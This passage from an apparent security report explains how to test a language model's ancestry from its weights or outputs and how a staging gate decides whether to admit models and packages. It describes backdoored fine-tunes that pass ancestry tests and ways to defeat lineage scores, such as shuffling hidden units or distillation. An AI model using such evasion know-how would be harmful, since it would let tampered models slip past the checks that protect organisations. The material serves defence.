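Training from scratch starts with random weights, so two laboratories that use the same design and the same data still end up with unrelated weights. Fine-tuning starts with the parent's finished weights and usually changes each one only slightly.

A simple way to measure this closeness is cosine similarity. If *a* and *b* are the two models' weights, written as long lists in the same order, then

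cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|),

where |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares of a's entries. The result is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and close to 0 for long lists that have nothing to do with each other.

Suppose a base model has four weights: 2, −1, 3 and 1. Fine-tuning changes them to 2.1, −0.9, 2.9 and 1.2, which have a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the originals. An independent model with the weights 1, 3, −1 and 2 scores −0.13 against the same base. With only four weights, an unrelated model could easily score 0.5 by chance, but chance similarity shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of weights. For half a million weights, it is typically around 0.001. In Bin Adil and Aamir's test, a compressed copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

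The resemblance can survive a lot of further training. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) could still link the mathematics model Llemma to Llama 2 after training on 750 billion more tokens, over a third of the number used to train Llama 2.

### From a score to a verdict

In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between certain weight statistics of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied that its model came from Alibaba's. Bin Adil and Aamir recall that people argued about the number for days before anyone compared it with scores for unrelated pairs of models. Those pairs score roughly 0.3 to 0.7 on the same measure, so a score of 0.6 would not have been evidence of shared ancestry.

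A lineage test therefore needs a baseline:

1. Compute the score between the downloaded model and its claimed base.
2. Compute the same score between that base and several independently trained models, preferably of the same design.
3. Set the threshold at the highest score among the independent models.
4. Accept the claimed relationship only if the download scores above the threshold.

If a new independent model is equally likely to land anywhere in a ranking with *n* other independent models, it has a 1/(n + 1) chance of ranking above them all. With seven comparison models, the test can therefore guarantee only a 12.5% false-alarm rate. A 5% rate requires 19 models and a 1% rate requires 99, but few designs have that many independent models. Ten fine-tuned versions of one base don't count as ten independent models, because they share an origin.

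Zhu and colleagues devised a test that needs no comparison models. The hidden units inside a layer (the intermediate values it computes) have no natural order, so unit 17 in an independent model has no special connection to unit 17 in the base model. Fine-tuning leaves each unit recognisable in its original position. The test pairs each unit in one model with its closest match in the other and checks whether the pairs fall in the original order. An independent model should produce a random order, so the researchers can calculate the exact probability that such a model would match the original order this closely by chance. Among 210 pairs of models with the Llama 2 design, the test identified all 69 related pairs.

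Someone can defeat this test by shuffling the model's hidden units after fine-tuning, which leaves its answers unchanged. Zhu and colleagues built a second test that lines the units up again before comparing them. This test doesn't give an exact probability, but its results on 141 pairs of independent models behaved like exact probabilities. It also works between models with different designs. For example, it identified which layers of Llama 3.1 8B had gone into the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

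### A score that shuffling doesn't change

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, avoid the need to line up the units. A language model is a stack of blocks, each of which adds a correction to the signal passing through. Inside a block, one weight matrix, W_in, feeds the hidden units and another, W_out, reads them. The method multiplies the two:

M = W_out × W_in.

Every entry of M is a sum over all the hidden units, so shuffling the units leaves M unchanged. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones also leaves M unchanged.

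M can't serve as a fingerprint yet, because training gives the matrix a strong diagonal in any model of this kind, related or not. Thakur and Khoury remove this shared part by subtracting the average of the diagonal entries from each of them:

R = M − (tr(M)/d) × I,

where tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal, d is the number of rows and I is the identity matrix. The lineage score is the cosine similarity between the two models' R matrices, averaged over all the blocks. An invented example with 2 × 2 matrices shows why the subtraction matters.

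| Model | M (row 1; row 2) | R (row 1; row 2) | Cosine with base, using M | Cosine with base, using R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −4, 1; 2, −2 | −1, 1; 2, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned | −4.2, 1.1; 1.9, −2 | −1.1, 1.1; 1.9, 1.1 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Independent | −2, 1; 0.5, −4 | 1, 1; 0.5, −1 | 0.78 | 0 |

Thakur and Khoury tested the score on GPT-2-style models with 30 million parameters. Every descendant scored at least 0.855, even with 70% of its weights removed, and no unrelated model scored above 0.004. They then compared Llama 2 7B with ten public models. The chat version and Vicuna scored above 0.99, and CodeLlama, which had much more additional training, scored 0.336. The other seven, independent models of the same design, scored within 0.0004 of zero. Seven models are too few for a strong formal guarantee, but the gap between their scores and those of the descendants is wide enough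 to be convincing.

The score works only on models with the same number of layers and the same width. It can also fail against someone who hides a model's origin. In an experiment on a small network, the researchers adjusted the weights until the score fell to the level of an unrelated model, and the network's error rose by 1.5%. Pushing the score reliably below that level raised the error by 12%. Nobody knows whether hiding the origin of a large language model would raise its error as little.

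### modelDNA: a test from a small sample

modelDNA is a tool that anyone can use on a Hugging Face model, whereas most lineage research comes as code for one experiment. It reads 100 to 300 megabytes in about two minutes, instead of downloading the whole model, which would be about 15 gigabytes for seven billion parameters. It uses each matrix's role, layer and size to choose which positions to read, so it samples two models of the same shape at exactly the same positions.

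The tool combines four kinds of evidence: the spread of the weights in each layer, the small vectors that rescale signals between layers, the cosine similarity of the sampled weights, and each matrix's largest singular values. The singular values summarize a matrix's overall structure and don't change when its rows or columns are shuffled. The tool compares this evidence with 37 known base models and converts the result into a probability.

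Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation worse than a missed relationship, so they set the tool to report a match only at a probability of 0.90 or more and to label anything from 0.50 up to 0.90 unresolved. If the tool can't compute one kind of evidence, it substitutes the average for unrelated models so that the missing evidence doesn't count toward a match.

Bin Adil and Aamir tested the method on 15 real models whose publishers had documented the parent, and scored 13 of them. It picked the right parent for all 13 and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons with wrong parents. The highest score for a wrong parent was 0.66, and the lowest for a correct parent was 0.94. These results are good, but the test was small, and a true false-alarm rate of nearly 3% could still produce no false alarms in 107 comparisons. Bin Adil and Aamir trust the rankings more than the exact probabilities.

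The two models left out of the scoring show some of the tool's limits. SOLAR-10.7B descends from a base model in the database, but its makers expanded it from 32 layers to 48, and the tool reported no match. For a model in a packed 4-bit format, the tool ranked the correct parent first but gave no verdict.

Of the tool's 13 mistakes, the most important for security was labelling a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 as a compressed copy. It did so because fine-tuning had changed the weights so little that their cosine similarity with the original was still 0.9998. A backdoor could change the weights just as little, so only a matching digest, not a near-perfect similarity score, can show that a model is unmodified.

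### Finding the ingredients of a merge

People often combine several fine-tuned models by averaging their weights. The merged model inherits from all its parent models, including any malicious ones, and a single base-model name doesn't show which models were merged.

Ordinary lineage scores can still detect the parents. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compared a merged Japanese model with the three models that went into it, and all three similarities were well above 0.5. modelDNA can also estimate the proportions. If *y* is the merged model's sample of weights and *x₁* to *xₖ* are the samples of its possible parents, then

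y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + αₖxₖ, with α₁ + α₂ + … + αₖ = 1.

Finding the proportions α directly doesn't work well, because the parents usually share a base and their weights are almost identical. The requirement that the proportions add up to 1 solves this. It allows the tool to subtract the shared base, *x₀*, from every model and choose the proportions that minimise the squared error

|(y − x₀) − α₁(x₁ − x₀) − … − αₖ(xₖ − x₀)|².

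Subtracting the base model's weights leaves only the changes made by fine-tuning, which tend to point in very different directions for different parents. Suppose one parent differs from the base by (0.2, 0, 0.1, 0), another by (0, 0.1, 0, −0.2), and the merged model by (0.12, 0.04, 0.06, −0.08). The merge must then have combined the two parents' changes in proportions of 0.6 and 0.4.

Bin Adil and Aamir checked the method against merges with published recipes. For Monarch-7B, they recovered proportions of 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, compared with the published 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. In another merge, the proportions varied from layer to layer, and the values they recovered for the attention layers followed the published curve almost exactly.

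The tool still labelled Monarch-7B ambiguous. It calls a model a merge only if the mixture removes at least 30% of the error left by the best single parent, because adding an irrelevant second parent can remove about 25% by chance. For Monarch-7B, the mixture removed only 22%, partly because two of the model's parents were very similar.

The user also has to name the candidate ancestors. When the list for a descendant of Monarch-7B left out its true parent, the tool gave a grandparent a share of 0.44, which reflected distant ancestry rather than the model's recipe. An unknown malicious parent would also be missing from the list.

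### Testing what fine-tuning changed

Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, combine weights with behaviour. They start from the idea that a parent's knowledge should equal what the child kept plus what fine-tuning changed. To represent the change, they build a third model from the weights of the parent (θ_P), the child (θ_C) and the parent's own starting point (θ₀):

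θ_Δ = θ₀ + θ_P − θ_C.

All three models process the same test inputs, and a small neural network turns each model's responses into a vector. A second network combines the vectors of the child and the third model. If the result is close to the parent's vector, the claimed relationship is plausible. Both networks first need training on pairs of models with a known relationship.

The score falls with each generation. In one family of image classifiers, it peaked at 0.83 to 0.88 for parents, 0.54 to 0.57 for grandparents and 0.39 to 0.45 for great-grandparents. Unrelated models stayed below about 0.20. A threshold of 0.3 therefore picks out relatives, and 0.7 picks out direct parents.

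| Models | True relatives detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V2 image classifiers | 99–100% | 0–2% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 image generators | 100% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B family | 97% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B family | 99% | 1% |
| Phi-4, Qwen3, Mistral and Gemma families | 98–99% | 1–3% |

Shang and colleagues also tested false claims that present a model's close relative, such as its grandparent, as its parent. The chance that a true parent would outscore a false one ranged from 95% for MobileNet-V2 to 99.9% for ResNet-18, with Llama 3 at 98%.

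Distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate an old one's outputs, weakens the method. Detection fell to 76% for a fairly good imitation and 36% for a poor one. Removing half of a language model's weights also made the method much less effective, but the model then worked much worse. The method requires more preparation than the others because the verifier needs the parent's starting weights and labelled examples of related models.

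### Which model came first

Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't show which of two models is the parent. That rarely matters when the claimed base is a famous model released a year earlier. It matters more for a chain of little-known models, where a flaw passes from parent to child but not back.

Ogawa and colleagues infer the direction from how likely each model finds certain texts. Fine-tuning on a task raises the probability that a model assigns to that task's examples, and its children mostly inherit the increase. If a model is compared with its true parent, exactly one task should show a clear rise. Compared with a grandparent, two tasks should rise, and compared with a child, one should fall. The researchers score every possible parent as

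largest rise − the larger of (second-largest rise, largest fall),

and then find the family tree with the highest total score.

The test used 25 small trees of seven or nine models, built from Llama and Qwen bases. With access to the actual training examples, the method found the right parent for 74% of the models. A simpler version, which lists the tasks each model seems to have learned, reached 84%. With similar examples that the models hadn't trained on, the method's score fell to 56% and the simpler version's to 50%. Random guessing would get about 17% in a tree of seven.

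Even these figures depend on favourable conditions. The verifier had to know the original base and every task used, and the tree had no missing models or merges. A company examining a stranger's model would rarely know that much. When Ogawa and colleagues used the weights instead, a simple distance measure recovered every parent–child link in every tree, but not which model was the parent. Weights plus release dates are therefore probably the better evidence for most purposes.

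### When only the answers are available

A company that rents a model through an online service can't inspect its weights, but can still test the model's ancestry by sending it prompts, as Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) showed in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*.

The test sends the same random text fragments to the tested model and its claimed parent, and counts how often the two choose the same next token. It then compares the tested model with a set of unrelated control models in the same way. The claimed parent has to agree with the tested model significantly more often than every control does, after correcting for multiple comparisons.

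Suppose the tested model agrees with its claimed parent on 520 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 430. A standard test for two proportions gives

z = (0.52 − 0.43) / √(2 × 0.475 × 0.525 / 1,000) ≈ 4.0,

which would happen by chance about 3 times in 100,000. If the parent had scored only 450, z would be 0.9, and the result would show nothing.

Nikolić and colleagues tried this on more than 600 models with up to four billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90 to 95% of the matches were correct, and the method found 80 to 90% of the true parent–child pairs. They got similar results with 500 prompts by choosing them more carefully. Those figures come from searching for a parent among many candidates. When they tested one named parent, as a gate would, nearly every match was correct.

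Using more prompts revealed more true relatives but made the matches slightly less reliable. With enough data, the test picks up small similarities between models that merely learned from similar text. Good controls are the main protection against this. On the more varied of the two collections, using only four random controls cut the share of correct matches to below 10%. A medical model needs other medical models as controls, or ordinary medical language will look like shared ancestry.

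Newer methods address parts of this problem. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) criticises naming only the single most similar model and aims for results with statistical guarantees. *Stemma* (2026) designs its questions using the known model's full probabilities but needs only text from the other model. Like Nikolić and colleagues' method, it assumes the service's operator isn't tailoring answers to fool the test.

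### What can break each test

| Method | Distilled copy | Shuffled hidden units | Different depth or width |
|---|---|---|---|
| modelDNA | No match | Three of its four kinds of evidence fail | No match if the number of layers differs |
| Thakur and Khoury | No match | No effect | Can't compare |
| Zhu and colleagues, second test | Counts as independent | No effect | Works |
| Shang and colleagues | Detected 36–76% of the time | Not in the main tests | Needs an extra distillation step |
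| Nikolić and colleagues | Could match, because it compares answers | No effect | Works |

Models of different sizes from one laboratory also complicate testing, because they may share a design and training data but no weights. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) compares how the overall size of the weights changes from layer to layer. In tests on more than 110 pairs, this method separated such related models from unrelated ones much better than earlier scores did. It can support a claim that a model comes from a particular laboratory's series, but not a claim that it descends from a particular file.

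### What a match means at a gate

Most of the weaknesses in the table help someone hide a model's ancestor, perhaps to avoid a licence or to disguise a model that people already distrust. A gate more often has to detect the opposite lie, in which a publisher claims a reputable base that the model doesn't have. Shuffling and distillation don't help with that lie, because the publisher needs weights that resemble those of the claimed base. The easiest way to get such weights is to start from the claimed base, which makes the claim true.

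A lineage test is therefore quite good at exposing a false claim of origin. If the e-mail company downloads a supposed Llama fine-tune whose weights are no closer to Llama's than an unrelated model's would be, it has good reason to quarantine the model. The mismatch doesn't prove that the publisher lied, because an honest publisher may have added layers or used an unusual format. Middling scores are also hard to interpret. CodeLlama scored 0.336 because of heavy further training, but a model with a third of its blocks copied from Llama 2 and the rest from elsewhere would score about the same.

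A backdoored fine-tune of a genuine base model passes an ancestry test because it does descend from that base. JFrog's credential-stealing model, for example, was made from Qwen3-8B with a small adapter. In Thakur and Khoury's tests, models altered with small adapters scored at least 0.996 against their base. The test is even less useful for an adapter published on its own, because once the company adds it to the base, the result will resemble that base whoever made the adapter and whatever it does.

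Confirming the base is still useful, because backdoor tests that compare a model with its base need the right one. If someone later discovers a flaw in a base model, the company can also test its undocumented models for descent from that base. Nikolić and colleagues note that the company can reuse the base's answers in every test.

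## How a staging gate decides what to admit

A gate has to turn several kinds of evidence about an artifact into one decision. An ancestry test may show that a model descends from Llama, and a scan may find no malware in its files, but neither result settles whether a company should use the model. Tan and colleagues describe a promotion gate, which combines such evidence to determine whether an artifact is promoted into a trusted environment for training, fine-tuning or deployment.

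The paper is a four-page design that describes the parts a gate needs well. It includes a plan for evaluating the design but no results, so it isn't evidence that a gate works.

### What goes in and what comes out

The artifact arrives with two sets of claims. Training claims describe how it was made: the datasets and their digests, the training code, the packages and container image, the settings, the chips and drivers, and the digests of the resulting files. Release claims describe what others need to know to use it safely: its name and digest, its file format, whether it contains custom code, the results of scans and basic tests, and the permissions it needs, such as network or file access.

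The gate can check many release claims itself, for example by opening a model file to confirm that it is in safetensors format. It can rarely check a training claim directly, so it has to rely on who signed the claim. In the design, training claims are in-toto attestations signed through Sigstore, and release claims go into an AI BOM with the scan reports and signatures attached.

The gate then allows, quarantines or blocks the artifact, and writes a machine-readable record in every case. Tan and colleagues give an example:

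1. A team downloads a model and tokenizer from a public hub for fine-tuning. Nobody has signed the model, and its format allows code to run on loading.
2. The gate applies its rule on file formats and scans the scripts and metadata inside.
3. The evidence is insufficient, so the gate quarantines the model. The record lists the missing claims, the scan's findings and what would fix the problem, such as converting the model to a permitted format or supplying a signature.
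4. If the organisation has a sandbox, it can load the model there. If the model starts unexpected programs or tries to contact an outside server, the decision changes to block.

The gate in this example doesn't need to find malware to hold the model. Missing evidence is enough.

### The order of the checks

Checks that only read a file should come before checks that run it, and some checks need the results of earlier ones. This suggests the following order.

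1. *Digest and signature.* Every later result has to refer to exact bytes, so the gate establishes these first. It can reject some files before they arrive. When KIberblick found the malicious model in Ollama's library, it compared the digest in the model's manifest and never downloaded the model.
2. *Provenance.* The attestations tell the gate which base model, format and permissions to expect.
3. *File format and static scan.* These find many dangerous files without running anything.
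4. *Sandboxed load.* The artifact runs for the first time, on a machine with nothing worth stealing.
5. *Ancestry test.* This needs access to the weights, and opening a pickle file outside the sandbox is dangerous. For a safetensors model, the test could come before the sandbox.
6. *Behaviour tests.* These usually take longest. They need the exact files the company will use and, for comparisons, the base model that the ancestry test has confirmed.

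The gate hashes a model before loading it in a sandbox, because a sandbox result is of little use if nobody knows which file it describes. This means the checks don't run strictly from fast to slow. Hashing a 100-gigabyte model can take minutes, while a typical sandboxed load takes seconds.

Checks that read an artifact also have to avoid running it. The malware in LiteLLM 1.107.0 ran whenever any Python program started, and *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* points out that the installer, pip, is a Python program. A gate that installed the package to scan it could have run the malware with the scanner's permissions, so a gate should unpack the files instead.

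The gate also has to unpack the right archives. Singh found the malware in all seven installable packages, but the folder containing it was missing from the source archive. A scan of the source archive could have found only the one added line that pulled the folder in.

### How much each result counts

A signed statement can contain claims that the signature can't support. Koch proposes a rule for this in a design for approving software and hardware changes. The company decides in advance which properties each source of evidence can establish, and the gate counts only those:

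trusted properties = properties claimed ∩ properties the source can establish.

Suppose the e-mail company requires three properties of a model: the right bytes, a known publisher and no code that runs on loading. The publisher's signed statement claims all three, but the company accepts signatures as evidence only for the first two, so the gate still needs a format check to establish that no code runs on loading. In Koch's strict version, the gate would reject the statement unless the publisher left out the third claim.

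The gate can admit an artifact only if the passing evidence, taken together, establishes every property the company requires and no result contradicts those properties. If one scanner passes a file and another finds malware, the pass doesn't cancel the finding. If a single pass were enough, each scanner the company added would make the gate weaker.

### A short policy

The e-mail company could write its policy like this:

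```
decide(artifact, purpose):
    put the artifact in quarantine
    record its digests, the purpose and the policy version

    for each check, in order:
        if the check does not apply to this kind of artifact:
            record "not applicable" and continue

        result = run the check
        record the result and the tool's version

        if result is FAIL:
            return BLOCK
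        if result is SUSPICIOUS, MISSING or ERROR:
            add it to the open items

    if there are no open items:
        return ALLOW, for this digest and purpose
    if valid exceptions cover every open item:
        return ALLOW, marked "waived"
    return QUARANTINE, with the list of open items
```

The company also has to decide what counts as a failure for each check. These settings are one reasonable choice.

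| Check | Block | Quarantine | Evidence missing, so quarantine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digest and signature | Known bad file, wrong digest or invalid signature | Valid signature from an unknown signer | No signature |
| Provenance | The record contradicts the files | The record comes from an unapproved builder | No record |
| Format and static scan | Known malware | Pickle, custom code, extra bytes or a scanner alarm | The scanner can't read the file |
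| Sandboxed load | Tries to send out planted passwords | Starts an unexpected program | The artifact won't load |
| Ancestry | Nothing | Scores no higher than unrelated models | No named base, or no models to compare |
| Behaviour | Uses a tool to send out a planted secret | Unexplained differences from the base | No suitable test |

The policy blocks only on findings that rarely have an innocent explanation. A damaged download can also produce a wrong digest, but downloading the file again shows whether that was the cause. Ordinary scanner alarms lead to quarantine because most are false, as an earlier section showed.

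Without the `ERROR` result, the policy would admit malicious models that the scanners can't read, like some of those in the DITTO tests.

Suppose the company downloads a Llama fine-tune in safetensors format. The model has no signature or training record but passes every other check, so the gate quarantines it with two open items. A reviewer looks at the publisher's website and earlier releases, then approves this digest for sorting e-mails. Using the same model later in an agent with tools would require a new decision, because a hidden behaviour could do far more damage there.

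### The audit record

Koch calls the record of a decision a gate receipt. For the e-mail model, a shortened version might look like this, with invented digests:

```
artifact:    root digest 6b20…
purpose:     sort customer e-mails, no tools
policy:      models-7, digest 52e1…
passed:      format, scan, sandbox, ancestry, behaviour
open items:  no signature, no training record
exception:   waiver 31, for this digest and purpose only
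approver:    model reviewer
decision:    allow (waived)
```

The policy's digest shows which rules applied at the time. Koch also requires the rules to stay fixed while a decision is under way, so that nobody can relax a failed check and try again. A proposed change can apply only to later decisions.

The people and programs that submit artifacts shouldn't be able to edit the policy, the list of approved signers or the records. A gate whose settings are stored in an ordinary code repository has the same weakness as LiteLLM's approval rules, which the attacker disabled using the owner's token.

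### Where the company enforces the decision

The gate protects nothing if people can get the artifact another way. Organizations commonly enforce its decisions in three places, and ordinary working habits can defeat each of them.

The company keeps approved models, datasets and packages on its own server, called an internal mirror, and blocks direct connections to public hubs and package indexes, so every download has to pass the gate.

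The usual way around the staging gate is a notebook, an interactive document in which data scientists write and run code. Many notebooks run on a cloud service outside the company's network, where one line of code can download a model directly from Hugging Face. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, a chapter of its AI Exchange guide, warns that ordinary supply-chain controls may not fully cover notebooks and machine-learning tools. The gap is serious because notebooks often have access to real training data.

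Build scripts can bypass the mirror too. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* shows that an ordinary install command, `apt-get install trivy`, brought the malicious Trivy scanner into LiteLLM's pipeline in March. The company has to apply the network block to notebooks and build machines as well as servers, and send its security tools through the same gate. A fast, well-stocked mirror also helps, since people mostly bypass it to save time.

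A mirror has to quarantine new files until the gate admits or rejects them, because without quarantine, a mirror that automatically fetches whatever anyone requests is only a cache.

The model registry doesn't move a version from staging to production unless the gate has approved its digest. This check also covers models the company trained itself, which never pass through the mirror.

People get around the gate by loading a model from a shared folder, often because they tested it that way. They may also overwrite an approved version's files to fix a small mistake. To prevent both, the company can allow production servers to load models only from the approved store and block changes to files already in it.

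Many companies run their containers on Kubernetes, which manages containers across a group of machines called a cluster. An **admission controller** checks each request to start something in the cluster and can refuse it. Koch notes that tools such as Kyverno can verify container images' signatures and attestations at this point.

The controller should require a signature from the company's gate, which signs only digests it has allowed. A rule that merely refuses unsigned images would still have admitted LiteLLM's malicious images in October, because the project's own pipeline signed them.

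The controller also checks only what is in the request. If an approved image downloads a model or installs a package when it starts, the controller cannot inspect that download. Teams often build images this way to keep them small. To avoid loading an unchecked model, they can put the model inside the image or have the serving software verify the gate's signature before loading it. Teams also commonly run a new rule in warning mode so that nothing breaks, then never switch it to refusing requests.

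Koch recommends one more check immediately before deployment, to confirm that the artifact and policy still match their recorded digests and that nobody has withdrawn the approval. This would catch a file swapped after the gate approved it.

A company that can implement only one of the mirror, the registry and the admission controller should probably choose the mirror, because it stops a malicious package before it reaches a developer's machine. The other two act later, when the package may already have stolen the developer's keys.

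### What official guidance asks for

The main government guidance comes from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and seven partner agencies in Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Australian edition came out in October 2025 and was updated in March 2026. An earlier section quoted the New Zealand edition on poisoned data.

It asks organisations to do most of what a gate does, without using the word:

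- Move quarantined outside data to internal systems only after automated tests show a basic level of security.
- Check models when retrieving them, and monitor them afterwards.
- Use file formats and loading options that don't run code.
- Keep a registry of the exact model versions that have passed verification and testing, and test each new version before approving it.
- Require an AI BOM for AI systems and keep it up to date.

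The guidance leaves each organisation to prioritise measures based on its own risks. It also warns that the effectiveness of security tools for AI can be hard to verify, so users should assess a tool before relying on it. It doesn't specify what to do with a model that has no signature, or how suspicious a result has to be before someone acts on it.

OWASP recommends a bill of materials for every agent, covering its models, tool servers, plugins, libraries and configuration files. It says the deployment pipeline should reject anything that fails signature verification or doesn't match the approved list, and the company should treat any component without verifiable provenance as untrusted. Its advice on models from less trusted suppliers is softer. It suggests that they "may warrant additional assessment", such as listing a model's layers without loading it, or running it in isolation and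 watching its network traffic.

OWASP proposes two thresholds for training data. The company removes examples that look very unusual and has somebody investigate those that look moderately unusual, which is close to blocking the first group and quarantining the second. The company has to find the right thresholds by experiment. A strict threshold can remove rare but valid examples and make the model less accurate.

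Guidance can also become outdated. OWASP's chapter still describes a standard for signing models as work in progress, although OpenSSF released the first stable version of its signing tool in April 2025. Both documents are useful as checklists, but a company has to write its own decision rules.

### Five artifacts against six checks

The table applies the six checks to five artifacts. Its results are inferences from how each attack works. Nobody has run these artifacts through a complete gate.

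| Check | LiteLLM 1.107.0 | Mir2k GGUF file | Dataset changed after publication | Dataset poisoned by its publisher | Backdoored fine-tune with true ancestry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digest and signature | Signature passes; a pin to an older version keeps it out | Shows the later template change, not the original trojan | **Catches it**, if the publisher released digests of the content | Passes | Passes |
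| Provenance | Probably passes | Probably missing, so quarantine | May reveal domains with new owners | Passes | Passes, or missing |
| Format and static scan | **Likely catches it** in the installable packages | **Catches it** with a check for extra bytes | Misses it | Misses it, unless the poison is crude | Misses it |
| Sandboxed load | **Likely catches it** | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
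| Ancestry | Not applicable | Probably passes | Not applicable | Not applicable | Passes, and confirms the base |
| Behaviour | Not applicable | **Catches it** after the template change | Might catch it after training | Might catch it after training | Might catch it |

A gate that examines the package itself can catch LiteLLM 1.107.0 fairly easily. The malware sent stolen data to litellm.dev, a domain that imitated the project's real address and had been registered eight days earlier. A sandbox log would have shown the attempt, unless the malware had delayed the transfer or detected the sandbox.

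Detecting the Mir2k file depends on the kind of scan. Düzgün reports that one of the two files had about half a megabyte of filler after the trojan, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would have missed it. A structural check catches both files, including the one with the compressed trojan, because it only compares the file's length with where the last tensor ends.

The last two columns are worrying because only the behaviour tests have a reasonable chance of catching these artifacts. The company should assume that its gate will occasionally admit one.

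Tan and colleagues therefore pair the gate with limits on what an admitted artifact can do, including minimal permissions, controlled outgoing connections, restricted file access and central logging. These limits help whether or not the gate made the right decision, so the company should apply them to approved artifacts too.

Tan and colleagues plan to test their gate on a reconstruction of the PyTorch dependency attack, a collection of malicious Hugging Face models and a set of backdoored models. They would measure coverage as the share of attack steps at which at least one rule fires. A gate that quarantined everything would score 100% on that measure. They also plan to record the gate's final decisions and count false alarms on clean artifacts, which will be better measures of whether the gate is usable.

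### Strictness and delay

Every extra check catches some attacks and delays some clean artifacts. If each of six checks wrongly flagged 2% of clean artifacts, and their mistakes were independent, the gate would delay 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11%, of them. A company that brings in 300 artifacts a month would have about 34 to review, which would take 17 hours at half an hour each.

Missing evidence can add far more review time. If half of the 300 artifacts had no signature and the gate quarantined those, the reviewers would have about 167 cases and 84 hours of work. Many reviewers would start approving artifacts without looking closely, so the quarantine would offer little protection.

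The company can reduce this work by varying the policy with the risk. It could admit an unsigned safetensors model automatically for an experiment with no tools, no network and no customer data, and require a person's approval for anything that will run in production. Tan and colleagues leave risk-based policies to a later paper.

Repairing a file is sometimes quicker than investigating it. Düzgün's open-source tool, gguf-radar, finds suspicious templates and hidden bytes without running the model, then builds a clean GGUF file with the same weights. The new file has a different digest, so the publisher's signature no longer covers it. The gate has to record both digests and sign the new file. Rebuilding the file doesn't remove any hidden behaviour in the weights. The Australian Cyber Security Centre suggests pruning, compressing or fine-tuning a model to disrupt anything an attacker may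 have put there, but this often makes the model perform worse.

Delaying updates also creates a security risk. After the October attack, LiteLLM advised the public to stay on version 1.106.2 or another version from before the attack. It was already giving customers of its private registry a release that fixed a separate vulnerability, and it planned to disclose that vulnerability on 27 October. A gate that took two weeks to check every update would have left its users with a publicly known flaw for much of that time. The gate should process urgent fixes first but still run the same automatic checks on them.

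### Exceptions

Eventually, somebody will need an artifact that the gate has quarantined. If the company has no procedure for this, people will download it directly, and there will be no record of the download. Koch distinguishes five decisions that people tend to group together as exceptions. The examples here are for the e-mail company.

| Decision | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Waiver | Suspends a requirement for a limited purpose and time | Use an unsigned model for one project this quarter |
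| Concession | Accepts a known defect in one case | Accept one pickle file that nobody can convert |
| Dispensation | Changes when someone has to meet a requirement | Let the supplier deliver the AI BOM next month |
| Acceptance of remaining risk | Accepts the possible harm, without treating a failed check as passed | Accept that a backdoor test can't cover every trigger |
| Deferral | Leaves the question open and doesn't admit the artifact | Wait for the publisher to answer |

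When someone grants an exception, Koch's gate marks the result "waived", never "pass", so a later reader can see that somebody made a judgement. Some requirements can't be waived, including the artifact's identity, the link between the decision and the exact digest, and the integrity of the record and the gate. Without those, nobody could tell what the exception covered. Koch's scheme has passed tests of its own example cases, but there is no evidence yet from production.

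The person who grants an exception should be independent of the person who wants it. For higher-risk cases, Koch asks for an approver who can't change the artifact, the policy or the criteria. Koch also doesn't count a second AI review as independent just because it uses another model or prompt. OWASP similarly advises having different people write, review and deploy an agent's configuration.

Requiring more than one approver isn't enough, as LiteLLM's relaxed release rule shows. According to Wang, the attacker used one engineer's stolen token to start the October release and another's to approve it. A gate's exception procedure should require something an attacker can't get by stealing a token, such as a hardware key.

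The company should also count the exceptions it grants. If reviewers keep granting the same one, the rule is probably too strict for the work people are doing, and changing it openly is safer than repeatedly waiving it.

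## When an approval stops being valid

A gate approves one exact set of bytes for one purpose, on the evidence available that day. The e-mail company's receipt, for example, covers a model with a particular root digest, used to sort customer e-mails with no access to tools. Several kinds of event can invalidate the approval.

- *A tag or branch moves.* The approved name now leads to different bytes. According to *Dependency cooldowns*, a running account of the 2026 attacks, the group behind the March LiteLLM attack rewrote the tags of another widely used GitHub build step on 24 June.
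- *A dependency changes.* The model file is the same, but the new version of the library that loads it may behave differently or contain malware.
- *The use changes.* If the company lets the sorter send replies, a hidden behaviour that could only have mislabelled an e-mail can now leak one.
- *Someone finds a flaw.* This can take years. *Original Sin of npm* (2026), a study of JavaScript packages, found a median of about 71 months between the first release of a vulnerable version and the publication of the vulnerability.
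- *A publisher revokes a key.* The company has to re-check whatever the key signed after an attacker might have had access to it. A cautious LiteLLM user would count from 10 October, when the attacker got in, and not from 21 October, when the malicious version came out.

Comparing digests catches moved tags and updated packages, but not newly discovered flaws or revoked keys, because those change nothing in the company's own systems. To catch them, the company has to follow security advisories and reopen the approvals they affect.

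### Reusing an earlier check

Running every check again after every change is expensive, so teams reuse earlier results. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, set out when this is safe. A signed record of an earlier check is valid for a new version only if it meets six conditions:

1. The signer is someone the policy authorises for that check.
2. The policy's terms for the check (its inputs, signers and maximum age) haven't changed.
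3. The context is the same, including the intended use, the deployment setting and the risk level.
4. Every input that the policy lists for the check has the same digest as before.
5. The record hasn't expired.
6. The result was a pass.

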